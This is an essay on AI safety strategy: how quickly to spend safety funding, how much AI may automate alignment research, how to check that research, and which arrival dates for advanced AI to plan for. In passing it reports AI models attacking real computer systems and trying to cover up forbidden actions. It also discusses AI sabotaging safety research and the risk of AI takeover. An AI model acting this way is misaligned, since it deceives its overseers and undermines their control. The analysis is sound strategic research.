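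How quickly a fund spends is a separate question from whether society spends enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even with no weight on the welfare of future generations. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year.

### When the danger is spread over time

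In Cook and Corlouer's model, research matters only at the moment AGI arrives, so finishing it early brings no benefit. If the danger instead builds up over months or years, early research is worth more because it protects against all the danger that comes after it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes that assumption. It models how an AI company should divide its computing power between safety research, making its models more capable, and serving customers. Capabilities rise over about 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe accumulates throughout. If the company takes the extra computing power for safety from its customers, it should take proportionally more early in the period. What it learns early applies to more of the risk still to come, and customers lose less because the models are not yet very good. In the main scenario, this plan lowers the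 chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. The starting risks are assumptions, so the results are better evidence about timing than about how safe any company would be.

Waiting can still be right under such conditions. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer has one 12-month pause for safety research and chooses when to take it. A later pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge from an earlier pause would have faded. If either is false, the developer should pause at the start.

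## What changes when AI does the research

Donors who expect a large increase in AI safety funding in 2028 have a reason to give before it arrives. AI systems that can do research may bring a similar increase in labour, and most of it could come in the last year before the deadline.

In the earlier example, people have done 4,000 researcher-years of work, and the total reaches about 7,800 by a deadline three years away. Suppose AI systems add work worth 50,000 researcher-years in the final year, bringing the total to 57,800. With logarithmic returns, an extra ordinary researcher-year is then worth about 7.4 times less than without the AI, and with a steepness of 0.5 it is worth 2.7 times less. The AI work also raises the chance of a solution in time, from 72 to 94 per cent if the difficulty follows the box from 10 to 100,000.

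The surge also weakens the case for favouring early deadlines. If the deadline is the arrival of dangerous AI, slightly weaker AI will probably be able to do research shortly before it, whether it comes early or late. Adding the same 50,000 before a deadline twelve years away brings the total to 108,200, which reduces the early deadline's advantage from a factor of 7.45 to 1.9. If AI instead multiplied the total by the same factor at both dates, the advantage would stay at 7.45.

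The surge may not come in time, however. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI contributes nothing useful in time, an extra researcher-year keeps 57 per cent of its original value, and nearly nine-tenths of that value comes from the case where AI doesn't help. Even if the surge is 80 per cent likely, about two-thirds of the value comes from that case. People who expect AI to take over their research should therefore still choose projects mainly for how useful they would be if it didn't.

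### The case for leaving problems to AI

In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, Lukas Finnveden describes how AI might do much of the work of making later AI safe. Models less capable than people should be easier to align than superhuman ones. Before superhuman models exist, developers will probably be able to run hundreds of thousands of weaker ones, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Two hundred thousand copies at ten times human speed would do two million years of human thinking in a year. The surge in the example assumes that only a fortieth of this thinking is as useful as a researcher's time.

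Finnveden also suggests that a cautious group could make time for this work by keeping up with its competitors until its AI was very productive, then pausing its dangerous research. Even a fairly small lead might be enough. At the rates above, a lead of one month would provide about 167,000 years of thinking.

Ajeya Cotra, who had led grantmaking for technical AI safety at what is now Coefficient Giving, defended a similar plan in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026. She says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of it. People often solve the problems of a new technology with the technology itself. Cars, for example, helped the police as well as criminals.

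Cotra expects AI labour to be most valuable in what she calls "crunch time", when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. By then, AI could also improve its own weak skills, such as moral philosophy or defence against new diseases. She would also like to slow down, so that the change takes ten years rather than one, and thinks people would use much of the extra time to put AI labour to work.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, even if computing power stops growing. If they are right, people can safely postpone work on almost any problem whose answer isn't needed until late in that decade. But the same progress would bring new dangers sooner, each with its own deadline.

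### How much AI speeds up research so far

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

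The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the speed-up may also be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

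Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Those using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The two figures are compatible if AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, since the whole job then takes half as long. A commenter discussing Kwa's post about Anthropic's figures made the same point about programming. If other work took half of everyone's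 time and each result needed both kinds of work, even instant programming could at most double output. Self-reports are also unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, which Cotra describes in the interview, AI tools made programmers slower.

Google DeepMind was more cautious in its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. Based on a survey of 12 senior staff, the report found no significant overall speed-up of AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but people still had to edit about 88 per cent of changes. An internal index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30 per cent increase in the rate was not statistically significant.

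This result is weaker evidence against a speed-up than it sounds, because the data could not rule out a 30 per cent increase, which is at the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, was also more enthusiastic than the report. According to the same article, he said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors and that the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement.

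Neither company's figures show how much faster safety research is going. Suppose AI doubles the output of safety researchers, but only in the year before the three-year deadline. The total rises from 7,800 to about 9,400, and an ordinary unit of work loses 17 per cent of its value. But an extra researcher working that year can also use AI, so she does twice as much work, and her year is worth two-thirds more than it would have been without AI. To produce the surge of 50,000, AI would have to multiply the field's output in that year by 33. The speed-ups that METR and Google DeepMind measured are far below that, and they come mostly from AI helping people, not replacing them.

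### When the help comes too late

Cotra's plan needs a period of at least six months or a year in which AI is very good at safety research but not yet uncontrollable. At a rate of 50,000 researcher-years a year, a full year of AI work would cut the value of an ordinary unit of work by a factor of 7.4. Three months would cut it by a factor of 2.6, and a week by 11 per cent.

People also have to notice that the period has begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer that is unsure whether it has passed such a threshold may lose weeks or months before it moves AI labour to safety.

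Another danger is that AI becomes good at speeding up AI development before it can help with safety. Cotra imagines systems that are very good at helping new models learn from less data and useless for anything else. They could speed up AI development for a year, then find a design that quickly becomes far more capable.

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner tried to forecast whether a tenfold speed-up from AI will come first to safety research or to capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. Wehner scored five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining personal judgments with ratings from three AI models. The table gives the averages, and a higher score means the area should be easier for AI to speed up.

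| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

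Wehner concludes that most capabilities research will speed up first. The scores are guesses from about a week's work, but the table shows what the conclusion depends on. Without the feedback factor, the averages would be almost tied, at 5.9 and 6.0. The weight on computing power would have to more than double to put safety ahead. Scores also vary widely within safety research. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93, above the 5.37 for improvements to the initial training of models, while alignment theory scores only 4.04.

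A commenter objected that capabilities research may also need taste and creativity, as it did when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wehner agreed that the forecast matters less if advanced AI comes from a new kind of system.

The order matters because faster capabilities research brings the deadline closer. Suppose it doubles in speed and a deadline twelve years away moves to six. The safety field in the example will then have done 15,300 researcher-years of work instead of 58,200, and an extra unit of work is worth 3.8 times as much. Doubling the speed of safety research as well would not make up the difference, because the field loses the six years in which it would have been largest. Safety researchers would have to work 4.8 times as fast to reach the old total.

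Fast AI can shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order, which extra people can't do. A 25-year chain of pure thought would take two and a half years at ten times human speed. If AI is available only for the last year before the deadline, it can cover the last ten years of the chain, and people have to finish the first 15. If a fifth of the chain's time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, AI covers only 3.6 years of the chain, or 4.8 at a hundred times human speed. Work that people do now on the early steps of such a chain therefore keeps most of its value.

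### Work that somebody has to check

Even if AI arrives in good time, poor feedback makes it hard to know whether its research is right. Joe Carlsmith describes two ways to check in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. People can judge the output, such as a paper or a proof, or the process that produced it, including how developers trained the AI. In practice they mix the two.

Checking AI research takes time. Suppose that checking a piece of it takes a tenth of the time a person would have needed to do it. In the final year of the example, people have about 1,560 researcher-years available. If they spend all of that on checking, they can approve 15,600 researcher-years of work, and the total reaches about 21,900 instead of 57,800. Any further AI output adds nothing until somebody finds a faster way to check it. A method that halved the checking time would add another 15,600 researcher-years,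 nearly four times everything the field has done so far.

Carlsmith finds some comfort in the fact that the same difficulty slows capabilities research and other sciences, so companies have commercial reasons to solve it. But he adds that mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and that AI may become good at science in general only after safety researchers have lost too much of the time they needed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay doubted that this is much comfort, because developers can eventually judge capabilities by revenue or the output of chip factories, while assessing alignment depends on fallible human judgment. The commenter added that developers can try again after a failed capabilities project, but may not be able to after an alignment failure.

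Judging the process means trusting the AI, and developers have to establish that trust before the research begins. If AI research is to begin a year before dangerous AI arrives, they have to know by then that the AI is not sabotaging it. People will have done only about 6,250 researcher-years of work by then, and AI will have contributed almost nothing. An extra unit of work on making the first AI researchers trustworthy is worth about nine times as much as one on a problem they will later work on, if the two problems are equally important and equally uncertain in difficulty.

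The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested to Cotra that this difficulty applies mainly to alignment, so AI could still help with other dangers. Cotra disagreed, because a hostile AI that might want to threaten people with a biological weapon would also have a reason to do bad work on defences against diseases. Nearly every problem that people hand to AI therefore depends on alignment, so alignment is the hardest problem to hand over.

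Trust that developers earn with weaker systems may also not carry over to stronger ones. In an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Resolution is pursuing several neglected lines of research instead of relying on developers' plans.

### Computing power and who controls it

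AIs doing research need computing power to run and more for their experiments. If computing power for experiments accounted for two-thirds of the effect of research input in safety, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for AI software, multiplying the labour by 33 with the same computers would only triple the year's progress. The value of an ordinary unit would fall by a factor of 1.4 instead of 7.4. That is probably too pessimistic for safety as a whole, since much of it needs little computing power, and Wehner gives alignment theory 10 out of 10 on this factor. But alignment theory is also the area with the poorest feedback, so people often find it hardest to check the work that AI can do with few computers.

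Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that companies won't use much of their AI labour for safety. None of them has said what share it would devote to safety, and they will be under pressure from competitors to stay ahead. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety. In the example, a year of their work would lower the value of an ordinary unit by about 1 per cent. The other 99,900 would bring the deadline closer. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith describes the extreme case, in which vast numbers of AI systems advance capabilities while safety research moves at the speed of human researchers.

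Work on how companies divide this labour can therefore be worth a great deal. Moving one percentage point of it to safety would add 1,000 researcher-years of safety work a year. If the change lasts a year, someone with a 1 per cent chance of achieving it through a year's work adds ten researcher-years on average. Cotra would like companies to report how much human and AI labour goes to safety and to raise the share gradually, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes. A law could require a minimum share, but regulators would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counts as safety research. An agreement between companies might break competition law.

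A foundation could also buy AI labour. More than 80 per cent of the grant money at Cotra's foundation went on salaries, and she expected that in a few years most of it might go on AI systems instead. This is a reason to save some money, but only if AI labour will be for sale. The leading company may keep its best model to itself, or charge much more for it because the same computers could be used to build a better one. Cotra suggests holding shares in chip makers, or owning chips and renting them out until they are needed. Owning chips still wouldn't give the foundation access to the latest models. She expects companies to be selling their models when crunch time begins, but is very unsure what happens after that.

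### Preparing for AI researchers

Some human work gains value from the surge because it makes the AI's work more useful. If a year of one researcher's work makes AI research 1 per cent more valuable, it adds 500 units to the surge, which is worth about 67 times as much as an ordinary researcher-year would have been without any AI. Nobody has measured how often a year of preparation produces a gain that large, but a gain of one part in 50,000 is enough to match an ordinary year of research done alongside the surge.

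One way people can help is by choosing the questions, since AI that works on the wrong problem wastes labour on a huge scale. Wehner recommends that people focus on developing new concepts and working out how AI could cause harm, and leave most of the engineering for later. They could also write detailed research proposals, so that the AI needs less insight, and record failed experiments for it to learn from. Better tests would help most, because among the heavily weighted factors, safety research lags furthest on feedback. Google DeepMind's report supports this division of labour for now, as people at the company are still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training has gone wrong.

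Marius Hobbhahn, in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, distinguishes automating procedures that people have designed from automating the research itself, including coming up with ideas. He thinks AI can already take over many safety procedures, but is much more sceptical that current systems can do the research. Automating the procedures now gives researchers something useful immediately and lets them plug in better models later. Wehner warns that such tools could also speed up capabilities research, but expects safety to gain more from them.

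Wehner also proposes that a company use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. At the rate in the example, one such month would produce about 4,200 researcher-years of work, slightly more than people have done on the problem so far.

Other preparations matter because AI won't help much with them in time. Cotra's example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. An AI may design an excellent mask within minutes, but someone still has to build the factory, and billions of masks take a long time to make.

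## Which arrival date for advanced AI to plan for

A mask factory that takes five years to build is a good plan if advanced AI is ten years away, but useless if it is two years away. The same goes for many degrees, books and political careers, so people who work on the dangers of AI have to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. Several of them argued about this in 2026. They use "timelines" to mean a person's probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive, and "leverage" to mean how much a given effort would change the outcome if AI arrived on a particular date. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had compared early and late arrival in a similar way in 2015, but most of them thought early arrival was less likely. By late 2026, some forecasters thought AI would probably automate its own development within about a year.

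### Why many researchers aim at early dates

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks most people in the field should focus on early arrival. In 2026 Greenblatt put the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development at about 25 per cent by September 2028 and 50 per cent by March 2031. Greenblatt also thinks work aimed at early arrival achieves more, and the blog Multiplier condenses the reasons into two. Early arrival is more neglected, because world leaders and many others will probably turn to the problem if they have longer. It is also easier to prepare for, because people already have a good idea of which companies and countries would build the AI, what techniques they would use and which politicians would be in office, whereas anyone preparing for 2040 has to guess.

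Greenblatt adds that people think more clearly about events that are close and concrete, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. However, higher risk makes research more valuable only up to a point. In the earlier model where each month of research cuts the total hazard by the same proportion, a month does nearly twice as much good when the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent as when it is 20 per cent, but slightly less good at 95 per cent than at 20 per cent. Someone who thinks an early arrival is almost certain to end badly should therefore expect less from an extra month of research in that case, though perhaps more from a delay.

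Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early dates to stay fairly useful if AI comes late, and late-date work to be less useful if AI comes early. In the example with deadlines three and twelve years away, the early date has a 7.45-fold advantage. If work for one date is useless at the other, the early date is the better target as long as its probability is above 12 per cent. If early-date work instead keeps 80 per cent of its usefulness at the late date, while late-date work keeps only 30 per cent at the early one, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent.

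Those percentages are invented, and the claim is more plausible for some kinds of work than others. A method for monitoring today's models might need only modest changes to work on later ones, and the people who developed it would keep their skills. But good relations with a president's advisers may be worth little after three more elections.

### What survival is worth at different dates

In January 2026, Forethought compared three cases, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its note adds a factor that the model with three ratios leaves out. Preventing a takeover by AI does more good if the future would otherwise go well, so

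value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

Mia and Will, the two authors, each estimated the second term on a scale where 0 is a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best, and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each of four kinds of failure.

| Chance of | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
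|---|---|---|
| avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| people with good enough values having power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

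Mia's values are roughly four times as high as Will's, but both authors give 2035 the highest value. The future without a takeover is worth 29 per cent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case on Mia's figures, and 54 per cent more on Will's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prepare for 2027 only if they could cut the risk in that case by more than 1.29 points on Mia's figures, or 1.54 points on Will's.

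The middle date comes out best because one danger falls over time while another rises. Mia thinks that if AI arrives very soon, the United States will probably dominate, and there is a 22 per cent chance that a small group then seizes control of it. By 2045 that chance falls to 7 per cent because progress is slower and the world is better prepared. But the chance that China dominates rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and Mia thinks this would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. If she thought Chinese and American dominance were equally likely to lead to such concentration, the chance of avoiding it would rise from about 79 per cent in 2027 to 94 per cent in 2045, instead of being the same at both dates.

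These differences are small compared with the likely differences in total effort. If work on takeover risk grows by 25 per cent a year and returns are logarithmic, an extra unit cuts the risk about six times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case. With a steepness of 0.5, the ratio falls to 2.4, which is still well above either author's break-even. The extra factor doesn't change the answer for a researcher who can start immediately. Forethought agrees that people with the right knowledge should probably aim at early dates.

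Its advice to funders is different because unspent money can grow. Suppose a fund grows by 20 per cent a year and the field still grows by 25 per cent. Over the eight years between the two dates, most of the early advantage disappears, and the fund does only 1.39 times as much to reduce risk in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case. That is enough to favour 2027 on Mia's figures but not on Will's. A rich funder would also struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027, since new projects need time to find and train staff. A later, slower transition might let the funder hire AI researchers in large numbers. Forethought therefore suggests that funders concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

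The calculation is reversed for people who want to improve the future beyond survival, for instance by preventing coups. Their work helps only if there is no AI takeover, so they should multiply the improvement they can make by the chance of avoiding one. If that chance is 50 per cent for an arrival in 2027 and 80 per cent for one in 2045, the same improvement is worth 1.6 times as much in the later case. Forethought expects the chance to rise with time and tentatively recommends planning for 2045. But it is unsure whether the improvement would be as large with the later arrival, because the people now working on AI safety have close ties to the leading companies and could lose that influence if governments or Chinese developers take over AI development.

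These estimates are very uncertain. Mia calls several of hers "illegible guesses", and Will was especially unsure about reflection and bargaining. Those guesses matter more than the reasoning about coups and China, because the last two probabilities in the table account for nearly all the difference between 2027 and 2035. Mia's probabilities for 2045 also multiply to 0.157, not 0.14 as stated, and correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 to about 75 per cent. The authors initially expected the latest date to look best, and they write that a slightly different model, or doing the exercise on another day, could have ranked the earliest date first.

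The ranking of dates is therefore weak evidence, but the distinction between kinds of work doesn't depend on it. School outreach, support for candidates in state elections, and building a community of safety researchers in China all take years to produce results. Detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Forethought judged that work against takeover had the most leverage if AI was two to ten years away, but by December 2026 the end of 2027 was only about a year away.

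### Projects that take five to ten years

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should not choose between early and late arrival, because well-informed experts disagree widely and many are very unsure. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it arrives in three to a hundred years. He recommends hedging, which means doing somewhat more for early dates than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this, and suspects that people already working on AI risk may do too much, in effect betting on an early arrival.

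If returns diminish, there is a limit to how much hedging is worthwhile. In the same example, with a 20 per cent chance of the early deadline, an extra unit of work aimed at that date was worth 1.9 times as much as one aimed at the late date. If enough people switch to raise the early total from 7,800 to about 14,600 researcher-years while the late total stays the same, an extra unit is worth the same for either date, and the next person has no reason to prefer the early one.

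Ord's main example of a long project is a book. He allows five years for planning, writing, publishing and finding readers, and puts the chance that transformative AI comes first at one in five. The book therefore keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have without that risk. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage giving, has since attracted more than 10,000 members. Growth like that can make a slow project far more valuable than anything its founders could do alone in three years.

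The 80 per cent is only the chance that the book will be in time. The writer also has to consider what else she could do with those years. If work has three times as much leverage when AI arrives within five years, the 20 per cent chance of early arrival accounts for 43 per cent of the expected value of direct work that would help at any date. To be the better choice, the book then has to be 1.75 times as useful as direct work in the later cases, instead of the 1.25 times needed if leverage were equal. Ord acknowledges that direct work now has an extra advantage because it is neglected, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of missing the date. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

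A late arrival would also happen in a less familiar world. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may lead, China may have its own advanced chips, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. He takes this as a reason to keep an open mind about policies that look impossible today and to be less willing to compromise one's values to please the people now in power. The possibility of a late arrival is also a reason to be careful with public warnings. If people make a sharp public prediction for 2027 and nothing happens, they may have lost their credibility by the time they need it.

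One reader of the essay replied that even specialists hedge too little against advanced AI arriving early. The reader argued that researchers write about many problems other than alignment as though there were time to solve them, and that almost none of their reports explain how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon.

### Weighting decisions instead of arrival dates

The arrival date is also not quite the right thing to forecast if the most important choices come some time before or after it. The Multiplier post, by tlevin, proposes a measure called "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". It starts with the share of AI's effect on the future that people will decide in each period, multiplies each share by the leverage of work aimed at that period, and scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

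The example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that begins in January 2027. The graduate would be 40 per cent more effective in each year until the end of 2036, after which the degree makes no difference. Someone who plans only for transformative AI arriving at the end of 2033 would compare seven years of work without the degree with five years of work after it. The two options are equal, since 5 × 1.4 = 7.

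The answer changes if the important decisions are spread over time. In a conversation with the writer, Greenblatt endorsed putting about 15 per cent of decision importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent later. The student loses the first 15 per cent but gains two-fifths of the 45 per cent that falls in 2029–2036, or 18 per cent, so the degree is narrowly worthwhile.

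The leverage multipliers are 3 before 2029, 1 for both middle periods and 1/3 after 2036. The shares become 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which rescale to about 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent. The student now gives up 44 points to gain 17, so should take the policy job instead.

The writer adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and warns that they could be "totally wrong". With gentler multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2, the weights are about 32, 26, 21 and 21 per cent. The weight on the period before 2029 falls by more than a quarter, and the weight on the period after 2036 rises by more than half. The degree is still a bad idea, since it would be worthwhile only if the first multiplier were below 1.2. The exact multipliers therefore hardly affect this student's decision, but they make a large difference to how a foundation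 should divide a budget between the four periods.

The figure of 3 is roughly what the model of diminishing returns gives if returns are logarithmic and total effort grows by 25 per cent a year. At that rate, effort triples in the five years between the middle of 2027–2028 and the middle of 2029–2036. But leverage wouldn't stay level from 2029 to 2036 and then drop. If it falls by a fifth every year, and 2042 stands for everything after 2036, the weights are about 44, 38, 12 and 5 per cent. The first period keeps its share, while the years just after it gain share and all later years lose it.

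Decision importance also differs slightly from a set of possible deadlines, because important decisions may come in all four periods, while only one deadline can be the real one. A student who misses the first period can still affect decisions in the later ones, which makes the measure useful for planning careers. Planning research that has to be ready before one specific event still requires a probability for the date of that event.

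### What the forecasts of late 2026 change

Forecasts moved a long way within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described an early arrival in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. At the end of that year it moved its dates back and predicted superintelligence for 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved the median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change in August.

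The large change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November below 4 per cent. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

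Other forecasts moved less. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. It argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and equally bad if it has no fallback for a later arrival. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

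Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50. They differ mainly on whether AI could improve itself enormously without more computers or new data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, while Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify that much confidence.

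The table applies both sets of multipliers to these forecasts. Erdil's row uses the 20 per cent chance before 2029, with the other periods filled in to fit a median of 2040. The early-forecast row assumes a 60 per cent chance before 2029, in line with Kokotajlo's view. All figures are percentages for the four periods in order: before 2029, 2029–2032, 2033–2036 and later.

| Starting point | Unweighted | Multipliers 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | Multipliers 2, 1, 1, 1/2 |
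|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's decision importance | 15, 25, 20, 40 | 44, 24, 19, 13 | 32, 26, 21, 21 |
| Erdil, with gaps filled in | 20, 10, 10, 60 | 60, 10, 10, 20 | 44, 11, 11, 33 |
| An early forecast | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 84, 9, 5, 2 | 77, 13, 6, 3 |

A forecaster with a median of 2040 can therefore still have good reason to put most of the weight on the next two years. The result depends mostly on the probability given to a very early date, and little on the median. In the conversation, Erdil also gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent for that probability. At 10 per cent, the weight on the years before 2029 drops from 60 to about 38 per cent.

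The last two rows also assume that the arrival of very capable AI is the moment that matters. Greenblatt gave automated research about a 25 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, but assigned that period only 15 per cent of decision importance. If Erdil's 20 per cent is reduced in the same proportion and the difference is moved to 2029–2032, the weight on the first period falls from 60 to 43 per cent.

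People also differ in how much they can affect an arrival before 2029. A person who needs a year of training will miss most of the work that could still affect an arrival in 2027 or 2028. If that lowers the first multiplier from 3 to 0.5, Greenblatt's shares become 11, 38, 30 and 20 per cent, and the newcomer should prepare for the 2030s. As forecast dates move closer, an early arrival becomes more important for people already in the field to plan for, but anyone else has less chance of affecting it.

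Planning for early arrival is attractive partly because few people would be working on safety by then, but forecasts of early arrival can also prompt more people to do that work. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to work on them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that these employees include senior technical leaders. In the spring, Glass.ai had counted only 373 full-time safety staff at four leading companies, although that count may not have covered computer security, which is part of the new work. If other companies do the same, the total amount of safety work done by an early arrival date will be larger than past growth suggests.

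### A research team with a shorter horizon

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is an example of how a shorter horizon changes the choice of research. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely by breaking them down into parts people can interpret. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now looks for signs of bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words, and traces the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

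The weights above can be used to estimate what such a change requires. Suppose one project finishes in 18 months and another in five years, and decisions are spread evenly within each period. With the multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3, about 69 per cent of the weight falls after the short project finishes, and 39 per cent after the long one does. The long project therefore has to be about 1.8 times as useful once complete to match the short one, compared with 1.3 times without any adjustment for leverage. A complete understanding of neural networks could easily be far more than 1.8 times as useful as a better monitor, so the choice also depends on how likely the team is to achieve it.

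However, existing needs are probably a bigger reason for the change than forecasts. Lindsey notes that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written text may miss a danger. These would be reasons to want quick results even if superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2045.

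Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help AGI go well, with experiments to measure progress. That same month, the AI Futures Project was moving its forecast dates later. Two teams at rival companies reached much the same plan under different forecasts, which suggests that quick feedback and present needs influenced them at least as much as any arrival date.

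### What the sides disagree about

Some of the dispute is about probability. Greenblatt put the chance of automated AI research within five years at about 50%, while Ord put the chance of transformative AI in the same period at 20%. These are different milestones, but treating them as the same lets us compare the effect of probability with the effect of leverage.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Weight on those years, equal leverage | Weight with three times the leverage |
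|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Moving from Ord's probability to Greenblatt's adds about 30 percentage points to the weight on early dates, and tripling the leverage adds about 25. If Ord and Greenblatt agreed on only the probability or only the leverage, they could still recommend quite different portfolios.

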